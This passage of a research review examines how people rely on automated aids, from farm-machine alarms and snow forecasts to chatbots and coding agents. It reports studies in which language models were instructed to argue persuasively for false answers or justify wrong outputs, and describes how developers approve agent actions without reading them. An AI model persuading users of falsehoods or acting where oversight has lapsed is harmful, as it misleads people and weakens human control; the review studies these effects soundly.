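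They also warn that telling new users about possible errors can reduce reliance inappropriately. But given the scoring, people who looked more often were probably right to do so, at least for alarms in the false-alarm version. Sending off a truck too early lost 200 points and forfeited the 100 points for a full one. About one alarm in ten was false, so acting without looking lost about 30 points on average. Even if a look made a younger participant run out of time on a package, the difference was only 20 points, because the participant lost ten instead of earning ten.

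Experience was also a poor guide when the aid's reliability dropped to 60% without warning in the fourth block. Younger adults with the false-alarm version acted on 34% of alarms without looking, about the same as the 35% in the third block. Among older adults, the rate rose from 50% to 55%. Twenty minutes of errors did not help them, but a notice that the aid had become less reliable might have.

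Advance warning may also lessen the effect of a first failure. Mayer and colleagues describe an experiment by Wickens, Helleberg and Xu (2002) in which pilots who knew that an automated system was imperfect reduced their reliance less after it erred than pilots who didn't know. Flattering labels can have the opposite effect. In a luggage-screening study by Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007), people at first followed a 70% reliable aid more when it was labeled "expert" instead of "novice", but they reduced their reliance after seeing it make mistakes.

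### Showing the data behind the advice

A designer can show users the information behind each piece of advice instead of describing the aid's errors in advance. Researchers call showing this information transparency. Short tested it with the snow forecasts for school closures. Each student saw ten forecasts without raw data and ten with it. The data were a map of the storm and wind, and icons for temperature, humidity and air pressure that turned red when the readings suggested heavy snow.

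In the first experiment, the raw data always agreed with the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong. In the second, the data agreed with the snow that actually fell, so a student who could read them might spot a faulty forecast.

| Effect of adding raw data | Data matched the forecast | Data matched the actual snowfall |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before seeing the outcome | Higher | Higher |
| Trust at the end | No clear change | Higher, mainly at 70% reliability |
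| Forecasts followed | No clear change | Fewer |
| Correct decisions | Fewer | No clear change |

Seeing raw data made students trust individual forecasts more, even when the data could not reveal an error. When the data could reveal errors, students followed fewer forecasts but were no more accurate, so about half of the additional forecasts they rejected must have been right. That is still slightly better than rejecting forecasts at random, because most of the forecasts were right.

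The raw data were hard to use near six inches of snow, the depth at which the school was supposed to close. Two signs of heavy snow stood for four to six inches and three stood for six to eight, so two signs could be consistent with closing or staying open. Short did not tell students about this conversion, and several said that the data confused them.

Another possible cause of the fall in accuracy in the first experiment is that the forecasts shown with raw data differed from those shown without it. Students were least willing to follow a forecast of exactly six inches. For the 90% reliable forecaster, one of the two six-inch forecasts without raw data was wrong, so a student who rejected both made one right decision. With raw data, both were right, so rejecting them produced two mistakes. The second experiment used the same forecasts, but accuracy did not fall, so data that could reveal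 errors may have helped a little.

Most students nevertheless preferred forecasts that came with the raw data (78% and 84% in the two experiments), and more than half thought those forecasts were more accurate, though they were not. A designer who only asks users whether an explanation is helpful could easily keep one that doesn't improve their decisions.

### Explaining the method or showing confidence

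*Transparent systems, opaque results* tested two other forms of transparency on students steering a simulated ship away from another ship. An aid advised them to turn left, turn right or stay on course. The students had learned a navigation rule that they should normally turn right and pass behind the other ship, but the aid sometimes recommended turning left because that was safer.

In the first experiment, the researchers told 72 students that the aid took this rule into account, along with safety and efficiency. The students followed correct advice to turn left 61% of the time, compared with 48% in an earlier study in which the aid had ignored the rule. The researchers attribute the difference partly to the explanation.

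That comparison cannot isolate the effect of knowing how the aid works, because the aid had also changed. The size of the increase is uncertain too, since the earlier figure for left turns is 63% elsewhere in the paper, perhaps because different trials are counted. According to the paper's results section, safety improved over the earlier study, but according to its general discussion, it did not.

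The explanation also did not seem to help students recognise bad advice. They followed correct advice to turn 72% of the time and wrong advice 68% of the time, a *d′* of only about 0.1. Knowing which factors an aid considers may make users more willing to accept its surprising advice without helping them tell when it has weighed those factors badly.

The second experiment had 56 students, half of whom saw the aid's confidence beside each recommendation. The aid's advice to turn was less reliable here, and it was wrong more often when the two possible turns were almost equally safe.

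| Difficulty | Recommendations to turn | Confidence shown | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 75–80% | 100% |
| Medium | 11 | 70–74% | 73% |
| High | 12 | 65–69% | 59% |

The confidence ratings had no detectable effect on trust, safety or how often students followed the advice. Students followed 61% of the wrong advice with the ratings and 51% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = .27).

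The confidence ratings fell when the advice became less reliable, but by far too little. The share of correct advice varied by 41 percentage points between the easiest and hardest scenarios, while the ratings varied by no more than 15. Students also followed less advice in the harder scenarios whether or not they saw a rating, so the ratings may have added little to what they already sensed.

Despite these results, transparency usually increases people's use of an aid and improves their accuracy, according to a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens that both this study and Short's cite. The benefit seems to depend on what the information lets people do.

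### What users can do with the information

An overall error rate can help someone decide whether to use an aid, but not which outputs to check. Knowing which kind of error is more common helps with that. A harvester driver who knew from the start that most errors were false alarms could have immediately started checking alarms and mostly not checking when there was no alarm. The younger adults took about half an hour to reach this strategy.

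Users who know when an aid tends to fail can better choose which of its recommendations to double-check. In the second ship experiment, five of the aid's eight wrong recommendations came in the 12 hardest scenarios. Someone with time to double-check 12 recommendations would find five errors by choosing those scenarios, but only about three by choosing at random.

Knowing how the machine fails is most useful when the user can check whether it is right. The harvester drivers could look at the field and see whether there was a deer, so they needed only to know when to look. The students steering ships could only study the same display again, and nothing on it would show them the right answer before they had to turn.

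When users can't check an aid's answer, information about its errors helps only if it changes which answer they should choose. Suppose an aid recommends turning left. A student who has no idea which turn is safer should follow it whether it is 65% or 80% likely to be right. The aid's confidence rating matters only to a student whose own judgement could be more reliable than the aid's in that scenario. The lowest rating in the experiment was 65%, so a novice who took the ratings at face value had little reason to reject any advice.

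This may also explain why informed participants in the mine search did no better. They could inspect each image, but the researchers note that novices may mistake a false alarm for a real mine, or a miss for an empty seabed. Knowing to expect more false alarms doesn't much help someone who can't recognise one. The researchers recommend repeating the experiment with trained sonar operators.

### Knowing the machine and knowing the work

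Mayer and colleagues summarise a paper by Wilkison, Fisk and Rogers as showing that people need to know how an automated system works to rely on it well, and that they make more critical errors with too little explanation or training. But the experiment in Wilkison's 2008 thesis, which Fisk supervised, was about a different kind of knowledge.

In *Effects of mental model quality on collaborative system performance*, Wilkison asked people to navigate a simulated city with a navigation system that was right either 70% or 100% of the time. The study varied how well people understood the city, not how well they understood the system. People with a good mental map noticed when the system was wrong and chose efficient routes. Those with a vague map were less likely to notice errors and performed no better overall than people with no mental map. If the later paper reports the same experiment, it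 is evidence for the value of domain knowledge, not system knowledge.

The thesis also suggests that a little training may help no more than none at all. A driver who roughly knows the city may know that the destination lies to the north but be unable to tell a wrong turn from a sensible detour. Similarly, Short's students knew which signs pointed to snow but not how much.

Domain knowledge helps people recognise and correct an error, while system knowledge lets them anticipate where one is likely. It also helps after an error. For example, a driver who knows that the navigation system has an outdated map of one district can keep using the system elsewhere.

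Users often need to know both how the machine fails and the domain in which they use it. Suppose a manual warns that an obstacle detector tends to miss animals in tall crops near woodland. A farmer would recognise such places and know when deer are likely to be there, while a novice might remember the warning but not apply it in time. A farmer who has not read the manual might trust the detector when it gives no alert in those places.

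None of these experiments varied both domain knowledge and system knowledge. The harvester study compared people with and without farming experience but gave them all the same vague account of the alarm. The mine-search and forecast experiments varied what people knew about the aid but used students or other novices. These experiments therefore cannot show whether system knowledge makes up for a lack of domain knowledge or mainly helps people who already know the domain.

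A suitable experiment would recruit farmers and non-farmers of similar age and ability, and tell half of each group which error the alarm usually makes. Some errors should be recognisable only to someone who knows farming. The information should help non-farmers more if knowledge of farming and knowledge of the alarm's errors can replace each other, but help farmers more if people need domain knowledge to use the information.

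## What changes when the partner is a conversational AI?

A chatbot answers in prose instead of switching a warning on or off, but it can make errors similar to an alarm's. If someone asks which medicines are unsafe to combine, the chatbot may name a danger that does not exist, which is like a false alarm, or leave out a real one, which is like a miss. The analogy is limited, because some of the reasoning that works for alarms fails for chatbots.

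### Invented and omitted facts

An alarm's false alarms and misses both depend on one threshold, so a driver who gets many false alarms can learn that it is fairly safe when the alarm is silent. A conversational AI's invented and omitted facts may have separate causes. *Two Causes, Not One* (2025) examines AI models that describe pictures. When these models left out an object, they had often picked up its visual features but linked them too weakly to the right words. When they invented an object, the cause was largely a misleading association learned from training data. The omissions resemble signals that fall below a threshold, but the inventions don't come from setting that threshold too low. If chatbots that answer in text are similar, a user who catches one inventing facts can't conclude from this that it leaves little out.

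A chatbot also has no silent state to signal that all is well. Its answer may contain a dozen equally fluent claims, one of them false, and omit something important. The closest equivalent to relying on silence is treating the answer as complete. A user can look up a suspicious claim, but an omission leaves nothing to look up, so only someone who knows the subject or reads further is likely to notice it. Domain knowledge may therefore matter most for omissions, but the chatbot experiments below all tested wrong answers.

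### Learning who to trust without feedback

Harvester participants could discover any error within seconds. Someone who asks a chatbot for career or financial advice may wait years to find out whether it was right, or never find out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test how much this difference matters.

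Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The advisor was usually a language model, which the researchers instructed to argue for an assigned answer whether or not it was true. The first four conversations gave the advisor a track record, and in the fifth it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, and others never did.

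The table shows how often participants adopted the model's answer in the fifth conversation. The model was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth.

| Experiment | Participant's confidence | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, feedback | Low | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, no feedback | Low | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, feedback | High | 67% | – | 21% |
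| 3, no feedback | High | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, feedback | High | 90% | 55% | – |

Participants who received feedback followed an assistant with a good record far more often than one with a bad record, but the record made no detectable difference without feedback. The third experiment provides the best evidence for this because it randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Those without feedback seemed to prefer the consistently wrong assistant, 48% against 38%, but this difference could easily be chance (*p* = .35).

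In the third experiment the assistant's last answer was always wrong and the participant's own answer was always right. The 67% who deferred therefore gave up a correct answer, so the figure does not measure good decisions. These participants were in much the same position as harvester participants who met the exception error after learning where errors usually occurred. But they had good reason to defer, because feedback had shown them that two of their own four confident answers were wrong, while the assistant had been right every time. By Laplace's rule, its next answer had a five in six chance of being right. The chance was one in six for the consistently wrong assistant, so the 21% who followed it had much less reason to.

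Participants in the first experiment could have made more use of the assistant's record. When a question has only two answers, an advisor that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the user can choose the other answer. Yet 61% still followed the assistant that had been wrong four times. People who had used it rated their willingness to follow its advice in real life at an average of 2.5 out of 7, so their stated trust had fallen further than their reliance.

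Without feedback, people also noticed mistakes but did not rely less on the assistant that made them. In the second experiment, they correctly judged that the consistently right assistant had made fewer mistakes than the others, but they followed all three about equally. In the early conversations of the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them, they accepted 81% of its true claims and 48% of its false ones. Resisting about half of the false claims did not make them more wary of the assistant.

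True claims had an advantage only when participants were already confident. In an analysis of all four experiments, the model was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood if the participant was 90% confident, but only about one point more persuasive if the participant was 50% confident. People who were both confident and right were harder to mislead, but this offers little protection to someone who consults a chatbot because they do not know the answer. Confidence was also a poor sign of knowledge, since 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Participants who rated themselves more expert in a subject answered more accurately at first, but they were no better at resisting the model's arguments.

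In the third experiment, some participants received something closer to an alarm: a one-line hint giving the supposedly correct answer, with no argument and no chance to reply. They abandoned their own correct answer 17% of the time, compared with 42% for those who had a conversation. With feedback, a good record increased reliance on hints as well, from 6% to 25%. Conversation therefore made wrong advice much more persuasive, but there was no clear sign that it changed how well people learned from the advisor's record.

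Reliance on the models began high and fell when feedback exposed errors, whereas harvester participants checked nearly everything at first and less later. This difference doesn't show that people naturally trust chatbots more, because the harvester participants could check in under a second. Jones and colleagues told participants not to consult other sources, so anyone with doubts could only question the advisor or reject its answer. Those participants also earned nothing extra for being right. Because the models argued for assigned answers, the results don't measure how often GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 is wrong in ordinary use.

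### An assistant that sometimes withholds advice

Developers can have a chatbot withhold advice when its answer is likely to be poor. This is somewhat like an alarm staying silent, except that the user's question remains unanswered.

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to such an assistant. Each of 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. For each decision, they chose an option, saw advice written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and could then change their choice. For about half of the participants, the message "No advice available" replaced the advice on two of the middle four decisions. The others received advice every time. Participants were never told whether their choices were good.

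The table shows how often people switched to the recommended option in the last two decisions, when everyone received advice.

| | Advice every time | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves expert | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Did not | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect differed significantly between self-rated experts and the others (*p* = .016), though the small fall among the others could be due to chance. The effect depended on how much people thought they knew. When the researchers instead used participants' accuracy before seeing advice, they found no such difference. The tutors who rejected more of GPT-4's advice without being better judges may be a similar case.

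Withholding some advice seems to have prevented a decline in how often self-rated experts accepted recommendations. Wolczynski and colleagues looked at decisions on which these people had first chosen a poor option. With constant advice, the share who accepted the recommendation fell from 57% to 41% over the session. With some advice withheld, it went from 61% to 67%. The researchers attribute this to mental effort, because a confident person has to reconcile every recommendation with their own view. Self-rated experts reported less effort when the assistant withheld advice, but the researchers estimate that this explains only 2.3 of the about 15 percentage points by which acceptance differed.

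Accepting advice more often did no harm here because each decision had two good options and the assistant always recommended one of them. The experiment therefore cannot show whether self-rated experts became better at telling good advice from bad. The assistant also withheld advice at random, although participants had read that it would advise when its input was likely to help. An assistant that withheld its weakest answers would give better advice on average, so accepting it more often would be easier to justify.

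### Who checks a chatbot's answers

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review research on "hallucinations", or plausible but false AI output. They distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, and point out that someone can check an answer and still miss the error. Nearly all the experiments they review measured reliance, but few measured doubt or checking directly.

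*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) recorded whether people checked a chatbot's answers. The researchers gave 199 people six factual questions, each with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, and arranged for three of the answers to be right and three wrong. One question asked which global investment firm had recently committed $5 billion to a fund focused on India. No firm had, but the chatbot answered BlackRock. Participants could search the web or use other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

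Eighty-two people opened a website other than an AI tool for all six questions, and 63 never did. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people opened one (*p* = .92). Harvester participants learned to check where errors were likely, but the chatbot users mostly seem to have followed a fixed habit. They had little chance to learn otherwise, with only six questions and no feedback. The recording software and a prominent search button may also have encouraged more checking than usual.

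People who trusted chatbots more opened fewer websites. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as an existing attitude, but they measured it after the task, so checking may have influenced it. People were also more likely to search the web if they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. That belief helped them reject wrong answers but also made them reject right ones.

People who knew more about chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong (*p* = .012), but those who felt familiar with a question's topic did worse (*p* = .005). The second result is weak evidence against domain knowledge because participants rated their familiarity after seeing the chatbot's answer, and a plausible false answer can make a subject feel familiar.

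Checking answers on ordinary websites had no detectable effect on accuracy, although consulting another AI tool was associated with more correct answers. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions on which online sources conflict, so a search could easily lead to the same mistake. For such questions, the harvester's rule for when to check must also account for the chance that a check reveals the error, which was close to 100% in the simulator but much lower here.

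A chatbot's manner can also affect reliance. Half of the participants used a version with emojis, emotional language and the opening "Amazing question!". They agreed with its wrong answers more often than people who used a neutral version (*p* = .030). They also agreed more often with its right answers, by a similar amount, though that difference fell just short of significance (*p* = .057). The warm style probably made people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, rather than making its errors harder to notice.

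### What to show someone who checks

Checking a chatbot's answer usually takes much longer than looking at the field in the harvester simulator. In an experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), people who had the full article took about 46 seconds to judge each answer, roughly fifty times as long as an average look in the simulator. Designers therefore have good reason to make checking faster.

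Irons and colleagues asked 162 people to judge details that the language model GPT-OSS:20B had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The researchers also had the model produce false versions, and about 30% of the answers participants saw were wrong. One group checked the answers against the full article, another against three passages retrieved by a search method, and another against an AI-written explanation. The two acceptance rates below are calculated from the paper's figures for overall acceptance and accuracy.

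| | Full article | Retrieved passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Trust in the answering AI, from 1 to 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

With explanations, people missed more than twice as many errors, but they also accepted more of the right answers. The *d′* calculated from these rates was about 1.8 with explanations, compared with 1.9 for passages and 2.0 for the full article. The explanations mainly made people more willing to accept any answer. Whether that is worse depends on the stakes. Rejecting a right answer may waste only a few minutes, while accepting a false one into a medical database could do lasting harm.

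The test put explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers had instructed the explaining model to justify every answer, including the false ones, but told participants that a different AI would check the answers. An explanation that gave evidence for and against each answer might work better. Irons and colleagues also excluded articles on which participants appeared not to have used the supporting material, so the results cover only people who opened it and don't show what leads people to start checking.

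Blanchard and colleagues found little evidence that general warnings help. In one trial they describe, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how often medical students took diagnostic advice. In another study, citing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, probably because it made the answers easier to check. Describing where a particular AI tends to fail helped people find its errors in three tasks.

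Discovering that a chatbot has invented a fact does not always lower a user's trust in it. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said such experiences had not changed their trust, 20% said their trust had fallen slightly and 31% said it had fallen a lot. One said they trusted the information fully when a mistake would not matter, but only 70–80% when it had to be right. Some still used ChatGPT, but no longer as a main source. These self-reports suggest that people can adjust their reliance to the stakes even if their general opinion of a chatbot stays the same.

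### Approving, interrupting and reviewing a coding agent

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and takes actions on a computer, such as running commands or changing files. Its user can approve each action beforehand, interrupt the agent while it works, or review the finished code. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who start supervising earlier, when they configure the agent and plan the task. A user can skip one of these checks and still do another carefully.

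Users seem to change how they check an agent as they gain experience. In Anthropic's records of its agent Claude Code, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used it for about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced people did so in about 9%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users did so more often. Anthropic interprets this pattern as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

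The higher interruption rate does not prove that experienced users are more vigilant. Users who have turned approvals off can stop a bad action only by interrupting, while those who approve each action can refuse permission. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks. Experience with Claude Code is mostly system knowledge, so these records do not show what knowledge of programming adds.

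Requests for permission are rather like an alarm with a low threshold, because nearly all of them concern harmless actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of them and argues that many people click without reading. Clicking without reading would be a form of the cry-wolf effect, but the approval rate alone cannot establish that it happens, since a careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. Anthropic was also arguing for a mode with fewer requests.

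*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code afterwards may not reveal harm from these actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished program. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. Knowing about the danger evidently did not ensure caution, though heavy users may be more likely both to hear of incidents and to tire of approval requests.

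Users do not necessarily want to check everything. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users, 11 of whom preferred the agent to check in at important milestones. When Wu and colleagues' survey asked what would justify more autonomy, more than half of the responses were requests for agents with firm limits, visible actions or changes that users could undo. If users can easily reverse a mistake, it does less harm, and they can reasonably check less often.

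Knowing the task seems to help people get results from coding agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task from the transcript. An accountant who knew exactly which rules a program had to enforce could count as an expert without being able to code. Sessions counted as verified successes if there was evidence such as passing tests. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users at intermediate level or above. When something went wrong, 4% of novices' sessions and 15% of experts' still reached verified success.

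Part of that relationship may come from how Anthropic measured expertise. Claude rated users' expertise partly on what they asked it to verify and whether they corrected it more than it corrected them. A user who caught an error would therefore look more expert, and the session would also be more likely to succeed. Measuring people's knowledge before they used the agent would avoid this problem. Because the analysis measured success, it also does not show whether experts checked more often or chose better moments to check.

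Using an agent may also weaken the knowledge that people need to supervise it. Of the 21 experienced users in the *Hedwig* survey, 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 worried about losing their understanding of the code. A developer who no longer understands a program well is less likely to notice such a bug, even if they review the code carefully.
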